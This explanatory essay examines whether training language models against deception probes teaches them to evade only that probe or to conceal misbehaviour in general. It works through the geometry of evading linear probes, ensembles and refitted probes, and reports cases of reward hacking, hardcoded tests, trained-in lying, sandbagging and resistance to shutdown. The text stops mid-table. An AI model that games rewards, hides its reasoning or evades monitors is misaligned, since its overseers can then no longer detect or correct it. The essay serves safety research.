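# Held-out probes and the risk that models learn to evade monitors in general

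## Probes, training against them, and why some are held out

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as deception, from the numbers a language model computes internally. Suppose a coding model cheats by writing the answers that the tests expect into its program. Its developer penalises it during training whenever a deception probe flags its work, and the probe's score falls. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still be cheating in a way the probe no longer detects. To find out which, the developer uses a second probe that was kept out of training. Researchers disagree about how far to trust this second probe, which works if the model learned to evade only the first one but not if it learned to conceal in general.

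*The Obfuscation Atlas* describes a coding environment in which models learn to hardcode test cases without any special encouragement, and reports that obfuscation emerges when such a model trains against a deception detector. Hardcoding is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Reward hacking also occurs in commercial training runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the AI company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

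### From activations to a score

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but many properties of a text correspond to directions in activation space closely enough for a very simple classifier to detect them.

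The simplest is the linear probe. It takes the activations h at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) flag a text when that number exceeds a threshold, and their linear probe averages w·h over all the tokens of the text. To fit a probe, a developer collects labelled examples, records the activations they produce, and adjusts w and b until the probe's outputs match the labels as well as possible, leaving the language model unchanged.

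Suppose a probe uses three activations instead of thousands, with activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, 0.5, −1) and bias b = −0.2. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4, which the logistic function converts to 0.60. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe flags the text.

Reading a model's activations is appealing when its output may be a lie. Anthropic researchers argued in 2024 that it may be very hard for a model acting deceptively to avoid "thinking" about deception, in which case a detector could use the activations and ignore the deceptive output. Probes also need little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway.

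Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. If three cheating programs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cheating program scores higher in eight of the nine cheating-honest pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the cases backwards.

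AUC ignores the threshold, so it can stay high even when a monitor's scores for bad cases cross to the wrong side of the cutoff. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a probe that separates problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, with positive scores meaning "derivable". The probe came from the model before reinforcement learning. In ten runs where the trained model ended up bluffing, the underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the cutoff. Derivable problems still scored higher, averaging +22 to +27, so the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. A change in the model evades a monitor when it lowers the badness scores of bad cases, and degrades the monitor when it makes bad cases harder to separate from good ones. The bluffing runs show a good deal of evasion and very little degradation.

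### Putting a probe into training

A probe's output can be used as a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this while training a small model on toxic online comments. The loss increased with the probability of toxicity that the probe predicted from the model's activations. The probe was frozen, so training could lower the loss only by changing the model.

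Developers can instead make the probe part of a reward. The model writes an answer, the developer scores it on the task and subtracts a penalty if the probe flags it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model then gets no direct signal about which activations to alter, though researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Wehner and Fritz also tried a related method, in which they used the probe to pick the least and most toxic of five candidate answers and trained the model to prefer the least toxic one.

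Both methods are subject to Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Suppose that before training, the probe gives low scores to 95% of honest programs and 10% of cheating ones. A low score is then good evidence of honesty, because an honest program is 9.5 times as likely to get one. But training favours anything that lowers the score, including evasion as well as honesty. If the model ends up writing cheating programs that also get low scores 95% of the time, the developer will see the same low scores whether the model is honest or cheating, and can no longer use them to tell the two apart.

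A model may have to change very little to evade the toy probe. If training raises only the third activation, from 0.5 to 1.5, the probe's output drops from 0.60 to 0.35 and the flag disappears, even though the program may be no better. A held-out probe with weights (1, 0.1, 0.1) and constant −1 still flags the text, because its output only moves from 0.72 to 0.74. This is probe-specific evasion, in which the probe used in training no longer detects the misbehaviour but other monitors still do. If training also lowers the first activation from 2 to 0.5, the toy probe's output falls to 0.14 and the held-out probe's to 0.39, so neither flags the text. The same would happen if the model had stopped cheating, so a pass on a held-out probe doesn't by itself show whether the model has stopped cheating or is evading both probes.

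Anthropic has designed its oversight around this problem. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview uses "Goodharting" to mean a model's learning to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way that does not carry over to comparable situations. The company treats its monitoring and auditing like a held-out test set. When they reveal a problem, staff build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from another source. The report says that Anthropic trains against no monitor of activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions. Some fine-tuning data had passed through filters that could see earlier models' reasoning, and a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

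A monitor can still influence training when its score is kept out of the reward. Anthropic warns that frequently adjusting a model in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on that evaluation. A monitor that interrupts a training run can also create pressure to evade it. When Anthropic added a classifier for sandbox escapes to its reinforcement learning environments in 2026, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

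### What a developer can hold out

The most direct check is another probe for the same property, trained on other data or at another layer. Wehner and Fritz held out two such probes, each fitted to its own subset of the comments. This check takes almost no compute and needs no new labels. However, two linear probes trained on similar examples may rely on much the same features, so one shift in the activations can stop both from detecting the property. Both were also fitted before the model was trained against one of them, so they are vulnerable to representation drift, a change in how a model encodes a concept that occurs as a side effect of training.

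A retrained probe avoids the drift because the developer fits it from scratch to the model's activations after training has ended. This tests whether the property can still be read from them. *Honesty Is a Race* uses both a probe frozen from the start and one refitted at every saved stage of training. Refitting requires fresh labels, so somebody has to know which of the trained model's outputs are bad. Wehner and Fritz could get labels from an ordinary text classifier because toxicity is visible in the text. Someone checking a coding model could run its programs on tests the model has never seen. There may be no such source of labels for lies about the model's own aims, so a retrained probe is hardest to build where a developer would most want one. If a retrained probe succeeds, it shows that the information is present in the activations, but a probe already in service might still have missed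 it.

The remaining option is a different type of monitor that reads different material. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts the probe with the text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. Many current models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the answer, and a monitor can read that too. In the coding case, it might find a statement there that returning the expected values would be quicker than solving the problem. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought, out of concern that doing so teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning, and some experiments with chain-of-thought monitors support this concern.

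Some evidence suggests that different types of monitors have different blind spots. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against users who try to extract dangerous information, finds that probes capture signals complementary to those of classifiers that read text, and that the two together can be more robust than either alone. That result concerns outside attackers, and it may not hold for a model under training pressure, which can change its activations and its text at once.

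### Where probes are in use, and how well they work

Probes in commercial use mostly look for misuse by the user. Google DeepMind runs them on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and designed new architectures to handle them. Their best system uses the probe's verdict when its score is extreme and sends the doubtful cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This made fewer errors than either did alone, though with wide error bars. Anthropic has a similar system, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which adds roughly 1% in computation. Probes are still not standard. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* lists obstacles including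 the difficulty of telling defensive security work from offensive, and the need to build probes into the software that runs the model.

Deception probes perform worse, even before anyone trains against them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute in two settings. In one, a prompt told the model to lie. In the other, the researchers had trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English, and to deny it when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

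| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained-in lying |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on lies that models had been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score overstates how well it detects lies, because they had kept only cases where the hidden belief appeared in the chain of thought.

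The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt to induce one of the hidden behaviours, a secret belief about the user's gender, the probe on the answer also did badly, so it was probably never suited to that kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. None of this training had targeted a probe. A held-out probe can therefore lose much of its accuracy without any evasion, and a developer who sees one fail cannot conclude from that alone that the model is concealing something.

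Some deception probes may detect something other than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most reached an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers all came with a neutral prompt and the false ones with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When true and false answers both came with the same character prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

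Another test checked whether probes track truth or compliance with instructions. The prompt was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. Nearly every earlier probe ranked the wrong answer higher, as though it were tracking compliance. The training data was largely at fault, since von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on examples where truth and compliance conflict, and it passed the test perfectly.

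*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also supports the same diagnosis. Probes fitted only on contexts where the model was complying scored near zero on deceptive answers, but probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUC of 1.000 at the same layer, so the information had been in the activations all along. If the coding model is told to make the tests pass, a hardcoded answer complies with that instruction, and a held-out probe that tracks compliance could score the cheat as honest even though the model had not learned to hide anything.

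## The view that a model learns to evade only the probe it was trained against

A loss that includes one probe's score does not reward changes to any other probe's score. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a cautious case based on this in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). He argues that any penalty creates pressure to evade it during gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower the loss. But gradient descent generally finds the easiest way to lower the loss, and a change that evades one probe may not evade another.

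### The path of least resistance

How robust a probe must be depends on whether the model can do well without breaking it. If breaking the probe is the only way to do well, as for a coding model given impossible problems, the probe has to be very robust. If the model could also do well by behaving as the developer wants, as when it can solve the problems, the probe only has to be harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn, which Nanda calls a much lower bar.

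His evidence comes from concept ablation fine-tuning, which trains a model while deleting the directions in its activations that the unwanted solution relies on. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that the model then learns to rely on other concepts, and that it could learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned in general. This supports the idea that training will produce an acceptable solution if one is available. It is weaker evidence about probes, because the method removes directions outright instead of penalising a probe's score.

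The same reasoning suggests that if a model does learn to evade, it will evade only the probe it was trained against. Nanda's guess is that after training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one that works, though he lists this as an open question. When a commenter pressed him on held-out detectors, he replied that interpretability includes many techniques, which may not all fail together. Nonlinear probes might work where linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept might work after a probe for another has broken. But he concedes that training against reward hacking might damage the detection of deception in general.

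If narrow evasion is easy, the held-out probe stays informative, but the model probably keeps misbehaving, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a model by training against a probe. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops interpretability tools for training, accepts that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool it. The company proposes a principle it calls "not fighting backprop", under which developers should avoid pushing against anything the data requires the model to learn, because the model will find another way to express it.

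### How far a held-out probe falls

For linear probes, simple geometry shows how narrow an evasion can be. Let w be the weights of the trained-against probe and v those of the held-out probe, both scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. If training adds a shift d to the activations, the first probe's score changes by w·d. Because w has length 1, this change can't be larger than the length of d. Lowering the score by s therefore takes a shift of length at least s, and the only shift of exactly that length is d = −s·w. The held-out score then changes by

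v·d = −s(v·w) = −s·cosθ

Suppose a cheating program starts 2 points above the threshold of the held-out probe, v, and training lowers its score on the trained-against probe, w, by 4. If the cosine between w and v is 0.1, the program's score on v falls by 0.4 and v still detects it. If the cosine is 0.8, the score on v falls by 3.2 and v misses it.

In practice, probes for the same property can have fairly low cosine similarities. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes, each to a different set of 500 samples, and found an average cosine of 0.25 between pairs, ranging from roughly 0.17 to 0.33. At a cosine of 0.25, the smallest shift that lowers one probe's score by 4 lowers another's by 1. Wehner and Fritz attribute the low cosines partly to chance differences between samples and partly to the size of the activation space, since many weakly related directions in a large space can classify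 about equally well. The probes are still more alike than random directions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found similar redundancy in how models encode truth. They fitted a probe to several kinds of true and false statements together, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each had high accuracy on every kind of statement. If a model suppressed only one of them, a new probe could still use the others.

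If training shifts a model's activations by the same amount for every program, the model can evade the probe it was trained against, but the probe still separates programs as well as before, so lowering its threshold restores detection. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports this kind of evasion: the models' activations moved across a frozen probe's boundary while harmfulness remained linearly encoded.

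### Why a low cosine does not prove independence

The cosine between two probes depends only on their weights, not on the activations they are applied to. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In Ying and colleagues' data, they varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. If two probes both put a little weight on a direction with a lot of variation, their outputs can agree closely even when the cosine between their weights is near zero.

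Suppose three activations are uncorrelated, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the other two with a standard deviation of 1. Two probes have the directions w = (0.316, 0.949, 0) and v = (0.316, 0, 0.949), which both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.1. Each probe's score has a variance of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, and the covariance between the two scores is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Their correlation is 10/10.9, or 0.92, so the two probes give nearly the same output on most texts.

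The smallest shift that lowers w's score by 4 is (−1.26, −3.79, 0). It lowers v's score by only 0.4, as before, but it moves the second activation 3.8 standard deviations from its usual value. The shift (−11.6, −0.35, 0) also lowers w's score by 4. It is almost three times as long, but it moves the first activation by only 1.2 standard deviations, well within the normal range, and it lowers v's score by 3.7. If training moves activations more easily in directions where they already vary, the held-out probe will fail despite a cosine of 0.1. The geometry doesn't determine which shift is easier, because training changes the model's weights and the activations change only as a result.

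A better measure weights the cosine by the covariance Σ of the activations:

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 0.92 in the example. Ying and colleagues used it to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truthfulness would do on another, and it explained 98% of the variation, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They did not train models against probes, so their result is about how probes transfer between datasets and only suggests how they might fail together.

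Low cosines can also come from the way probes handle noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with the direction along which the two classes of activations differed. The median cosine was 0.30 for one language model and 0.23 for the other. A probe can give weight to an activation just because doing so cancels noise, so the weights vary with the training questions while the difference between the classes stays much the same. Two probes may therefore look different because they cancel noise differently, even though both depend on the same difference between the classes. Training that shrinks this difference will lower both probes' scores.

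A shift may still affect a probe even if its cosine with the probe's weights is zero. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that orthogonal directions can give statistically dependent outputs, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two orthogonal directions for refusal can change how strongly the network represents the other.

Comparing two probes' scores on cheating programs alone shows whether they miss the same ones. If honest programs are included, any two accurate probes for cheating will appear to agree, because both will score the cheating programs as worse than the honest ones. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 essay on training against model internals, adds that correlated monitors may share blind spots or may degrade together when a developer trains against one of them. A developer can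 look for shared blind spots before training starts, but needs a training run to find out whether two monitors degrade together.

### Training against several probes

An ensemble, meaning several probes used in training together, makes evasion harder because one shift has to satisfy every probe at once. Suppose k probes all have cosine c with one another and with a held-out probe. The smallest shift that lowers each trained-against score by s has length

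s·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

and lowers the held-out score by

s·kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The table uses s = 4 and c = 0.25, the average that Wehner and Fritz measured.

| Probes in training | Length of smallest shift | Fall in held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Very many | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Evading ten probes requires a shift 1.75 times as long as evading one, which may be enough to make honest behaviour the easier option. But if the model evades anyway, the held-out score falls three times as far as it does with one probe. A shift that evades all ten has to act on what they have in common, and the held-out probe shares that too. So an ensemble makes evasion less likely but makes a successful evasion harder to catch with another probe of the same kind. Wehner and Fritz expected diverse probes to share fewer failures, though the gains they measured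 were mostly small.

The calculation also assumes that all the probes respond to cheating itself, which may not be true. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on features that merely correlate with a concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. The probe it studies maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, and a correlated feature can widen that margin. If the cheating programs in the labelled data happen to be shorter than the honest ones, all ten probes may learn to give short programs higher scores. A model that writes longer programs would then lower all ten scores, and the held-out score with them, while cheating as much as before. Adding an eleventh probe fitted to similar data would not help.

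More varied tools might help, but they share assumptions too. Goodfire proposes training a model with one set of interpretability techniques and testing it with another, and concedes that a principle shared by all such techniques would limit how different they can be. It is more hopeful about expressive tools such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. A held-out probe also has to work on many kinds of statement. Ying and colleagues also isolated directions that tracked truth in one kind of statement and did little better than chance on the others. A probe built on such a direction might well be unaffected by training, but it would miss most lies.

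### Refitting the probe during training

Nanda makes an exception to his relaxed view for probes that a developer refits during training, for instance every 100 steps. He thinks refitting is likely to produce models whose representations no probe can easily read. He also thinks it would probably make the training more effective, which might tempt a developer to do it.

If the probe is frozen, the model can avoid the penalty by moving its activations away from one fixed direction, and a new probe can still find the property elsewhere. If the probe is refitted, the next refit finds the new direction and the penalty returns. The model can then avoid the penalty permanently only if it stops misbehaving or encodes the misbehaviour in a form that this type of probe can't read. Refitting therefore puts pressure on whether the property is readable at all.

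A commenter on Nanda's post objected to the exception. The objection divides the possible results of training against a probe into three:

- **x:** the model behaves as intended and does not shift its representations.
- **y:** the model shifts its representations, but a refitted probe can still read them.
- **z:** the model shifts its representations, and refitting no longer helps.

According to the commenter, Nanda accepts the gamble of training against a probe at the start because the model is fairly unlikely to shift to unreadable representations, but refuses it once the model has shifted its representations at all. The commenter sees no reason for the change. A model that has shifted its representations once will probably do so again, but the first shift is not evidence that the next will be unreadable. If the first shift was linear, the second probably will be too, so the developer faces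 roughly the same bet as before.

Nanda replied that repeated refitting and training will eventually break the ability to probe, because it puts far more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable". His reply holds even if the commenter is right about each round taken alone. Suppose every round carries a 1% chance of z. After 100 rounds, the chance that z has happened at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But this long-run risk is smaller if the model is likely to reform first. If each round also has a 10% chance of x, after which the pressure ends, the chance of finishing in z is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Refitting keeps the model from settling in y, so whether it ends in x or z depends on how likely each is per round.

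The limited evidence so far fits this reading. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* found that training a small artificial network against a constantly refitted probe made a feature hard to read linearly at one layer. The network could not do its task without that feature. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, the model could instead become less harmful. Training against refitted probes reduced its harmful answers, and a fresh linear probe still worked at every layer. This result counts against Nanda's exception, at least for harmfulness.

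Research on hiding personal attributes offers mixed evidence for this view. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) trained a text classifier alongside an adversary, a second classifier continually trained to predict an attribute of the text's author from the first one's internal representation. The adversary ended at 49% accuracy, about chance, while a new classifier with the same architecture and data reached 56%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered attributes with a separate classifier after adversarial training. Continually retraining the adversary doesn't necessarily erase an attribute, but a monitor with 56% accuracy would be of little use to a developer.

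The commenter also asked about a different approach, which appears to be the same idea described in a comment under Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The developer rebuilds the probe from honest and dishonest examples at every step and lets the training signal pass through the rebuilding. Training can then account for the probe following any shift in the model's representations, so a simple shift doesn't help the model evade the probe. According to the comment, a model could still defeat a linear probe by encoding the distinction between honesty and dishonesty nonlinearly across several layers, but training probably wouldn't often produce this result. Nanda's reply did not address this proposal.

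### What hiding costs

An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026 argues that the result of training on a probe depends on how far a model can disguise the relevant features without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training rewards the behaviour behind them. Training will mostly teach the model to hide the features if hiding them is easy and the behaviour is strongly rewarded, but it will mostly remove the behaviour if hiding would damage the model's thinking and the behaviour is easy to give up.

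Suppose the coding model earns 1 point for passing a problem's tests and can always pass by cheating. Its honest solutions pass 40% of the time on hard problems and 95% of the time on easier ones, so without cheating it would lose an average of 0.6 points per hard problem and 0.05 per easier one. If disguising the cheating from the probe lowers its score by 0.1 points per problem, training favours hiding on the hard problems and honesty on the easier ones. An ensemble or a better probe could increase the points lost by hiding, and a developer could reduce the points lost by being honest by removing impossible problems from the training data.

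The essay contrasts two cases. In the first, a model has learned to avoid being shut down because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Training against this behaviour with a linear probe would probably fail, since the behaviour is valuable and the probe is easy to get around. In the second, the developer has a tool that captures the deep structure of the model's thinking and uses it early in training to steer the model away from a shortcut it does not need. According to the essay, this should keep working. No such tool exists yet, and Byrnes considers it a long shot that interpretability will ever be able to detect all of a model's problematic thoughts.

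Comparing final losses leaves out the order in which training finds solutions. Gradient descent takes small steps that lower the current loss. If the training signal passes through the probe, moving slightly away from the probe's direction w helps from the first step, whereas learning to solve hard problems honestly can take thousands of steps. A model may therefore learn to evade the probe even when honesty would eventually have given a lower loss. Once it has done so, training against a frozen probe no longer pushes it to change.

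The essay puts the burden of proof on the developer, who should be able to explain why the features the probe relies on will withstand training better than the misbehaviour will. Its author expects that almost nobody who trains on probes can do so.

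## The view that a model learns to conceal in general

Some researchers expect that training a model against a monitor will teach it concealment that works well beyond that monitor. The argument goes back at least to 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal in an article for MIRI, *AGI Ruin*. In item 27, he argues that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concludes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

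The claim about harder detection follows from selection alone. Suppose a coding model writes 60 honest programs and 40 cheating ones, and a probe flags 36 of the cheating ones. If training removes everything the probe flags, 64 programs remain, including four cheating ones. Cheating has fallen from 40% to about 6%, and the probe misses every remaining case. But a held-out probe that misses a random 10% of cheating programs will still catch about 90% of those left. Yudkowsky needs a further premise to extend the claim from one detector to interpretability as a whole, which is that whatever hides a thought from one detector tends to hide it from others. He asserts this in item 27 without arguing for it.

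### From one detector to a chain of monitors

In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the argument into a rule. An AI produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can analyse M with a technique T. For the coding model, X is the program, M is the computation that led to it and T might be a probe. His rule is to train only on X. He argues that developers use T to detect misbehaviour, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

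The rule doesn't specify how broad a technique T is. If T is a particular probe, a developer who trains on it can still use all the others. But if T is probing in general, holding out a second probe doesn't help, because the model has been learning to defeat the whole method. Zvi's warning that a developer will rapidly lose the ability to know what is going on fits the broader reading. Like Anthropic, he also counts indirect influence, saying that any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or a later one adds some pressure.

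Commenting on experiments with chain-of-thought monitors, Zvi also writes that a little pressure teaches a model to avoid getting caught by not cheating, while a lot more pressure teaches it to fool the monitor, which earns more reward but is harder to find. The worry about linear probes is that the order is reversed, and that a model may learn to evade the probe with a small shift in its activations long before it learns to solve hard problems honestly. If Zvi is right about the order, a short period of training against a monitor could be useful and a long one harmful.

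Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but never on the chain of thought. However, he insists on having some held-out test that shows what the model is really thinking, with no training on that test or on anything "remotely similar". He considers the chain of thought the best candidate and would prefer several such tests to one. By this standard, a second linear probe fitted to similar examples is a poor held-out test.

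One reply is that a held-out test matters less for alignment than for ordinary machine learning. Parents do not usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just so they can test the child on them later. Training on more kinds of evidence might also improve the model enough to justify losing a clean test. But a developer who has trained on every kind of evidence can no longer check whether the model improved that much. Parents are in a better position because they can watch the child for years in situations they did not choose.

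Bronson Schoen, who has studied how models reason about their graders, made a related point in reply to Neel Nanda's defence of research on training with model internals. A developer who trains against a behaviour can still check the chain of thought that led to it. If training has put pressure on the chain of thought too, the developer can check the activations. But if training acts directly on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears from view, the obvious possibility is that it is now hidden in the activations, and the developer has nothing further upstream to check.

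On this view, a held-out probe sits beside the trained-against probe instead of upstream of it. A probe at an earlier layer is upstream in a limited sense, since later layers compute their activations from earlier ones. But training can change the earlier layers too, so their position gives no guarantee. Nanda answers that different interpretability tools may fail separately. In effect, this means a developer doesn't need an upstream monitor if the ones alongside are different enough.

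Schoen also worries that the burden of proof is backwards, because he expects companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has shown that it causes concealment. Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Zvi about straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools, but defends research on the idea in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. His example is the human brain. People feel something when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to particular activations inside a learned model of the world. If Byrnes is right about the brain, rewarding a learner based on its internal states does not have to destroy what those states represent, but this does not show that a linear probe on a language model would work as well.

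### The claim in its strong form

The strong form of this view is that a model trained against one monitor can learn a single strategy that lowers its scores on both that monitor and monitors not used in training, while it continues to misbehave.

For lower scores to show that a model has learned to conceal in general, the misbehaviour has to continue, because a model that stopped cheating would also score lower on every monitor. The same strategy also has to explain the fall on both the trained-against and the held-out monitors. In the earlier example, where all the probes had learned to give short programs higher scores, a model could lower every score by writing longer programs. It would have exploited a shared flaw without learning to hide anything, and a monitor that read its chain of thought would be unaffected. A model that had learned to keep its intentions out of everything a monitor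 might read would evade the chain-of-thought monitor too.

Kokotajlo's and Schoen's proposals can work only if the strong claim has limits. If concealment learned under one monitor carried over to every other, no held-out test would work, however different it was. Their advice makes sense if concealment carries over to similar monitors and weakens as the monitors become more different. The disagreement with Nanda is then mainly about how quickly it weakens, and whether two probes are different enough for a held-out test to work.

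### Habit and strategy

A model that conceals in general might do so out of habit, for example by encoding every shortcut in a form that probes read badly, whether or not anyone is checking. Or it might conceal as a strategy, only when it believes that something is monitoring it.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, promotes a vocabulary that makes it easier to state the difference between a habit and a strategy of concealment. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. Training strengthens or weakens a pattern's influence, which is the degree to which the AI would have acted differently without it. In these terms, a habit of concealment is a pattern that almost any context activates, while a strategy of concealment is one that activates only when the model believes a monitor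 is present.

If disguising its thinking makes a model think less well, a habit of concealment does so on every task, while a strategy does so only when the model thinks it is being watched. A habit is also easier to study, because a developer can look for it in settings where the model has no reason to suspect monitoring. How a strategy affects a held-out probe depends on what the model believes about monitoring. A model that expected one particular probe might hide from that one alone. A model that expected developers to read its activations in some way would have a reason to hide from all probes, including ones nobody had built yet, but it might not be able to.

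A model might also adopt such a strategy without being trained against a monitor. Item 31 of *AGI Ruin* warns that a strategically aware system can choose its visible outputs to deceive, including about whether it is strategically aware. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Zvi quotes, argues that a sufficiently smart deceptive model can likewise choose not to reveal its deception in its written reasoning, even if nobody ever trained on that reasoning. Kokotajlo wanted researchers to test, among other questions, whether a model can do this without practice. In his scenario, the developer has carefully avoided training on the chain of thought, but the model knows that someone monitors it and is trying to do something bad. If the model can still hide its intentions, holding monitors out of training gives less protection than it seems to.

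*Deep Deceptiveness* goes further, arguing that deception need not be a distinct property of thoughts. Deceiving the developers would advance many of an AI's goals, and a system that is generally good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one. In the essay's fictional example, developers train an early general AI against every hint of deceptiveness. As the AI learns more flexible ways of thinking, these recombine into deception even though none of them looks deceptive in isolation. If that is right, a deception probe could fail even if the model had no habit or strategy of hiding from it, because there would be no single deceptive thought to detect. The essay's support for this is the example itself, which is fairly concrete but involves systems more capable than the ones on which researchers have tested probes.

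### A model that aims at the grader

Reward-seeking is the best-studied candidate for a context-dependent strategy. A model seeks reward when it reasons about what would be rewarded and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, since either can occur without the other. In Meinke's example of reward-seeking without hacking, a model notices that it could hardcode the unit tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly.

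That model is hard to detect with any probe that looks for cheating. It writes an honest program because it expects a check, so a trained-against probe and a held-out probe would both correctly pass the program. But the model might hardcode the tests where it expected no check.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency in saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They define a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents the grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader includes a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor in deployment. They treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of situation, because the same model might think about graders on coding tasks and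 ignore them in ordinary conversation.

Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and then checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, implying that the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows. The documents include the other authority because a model told only that graders like a certain coding style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please users.

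In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told the grader rewards completion | Told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
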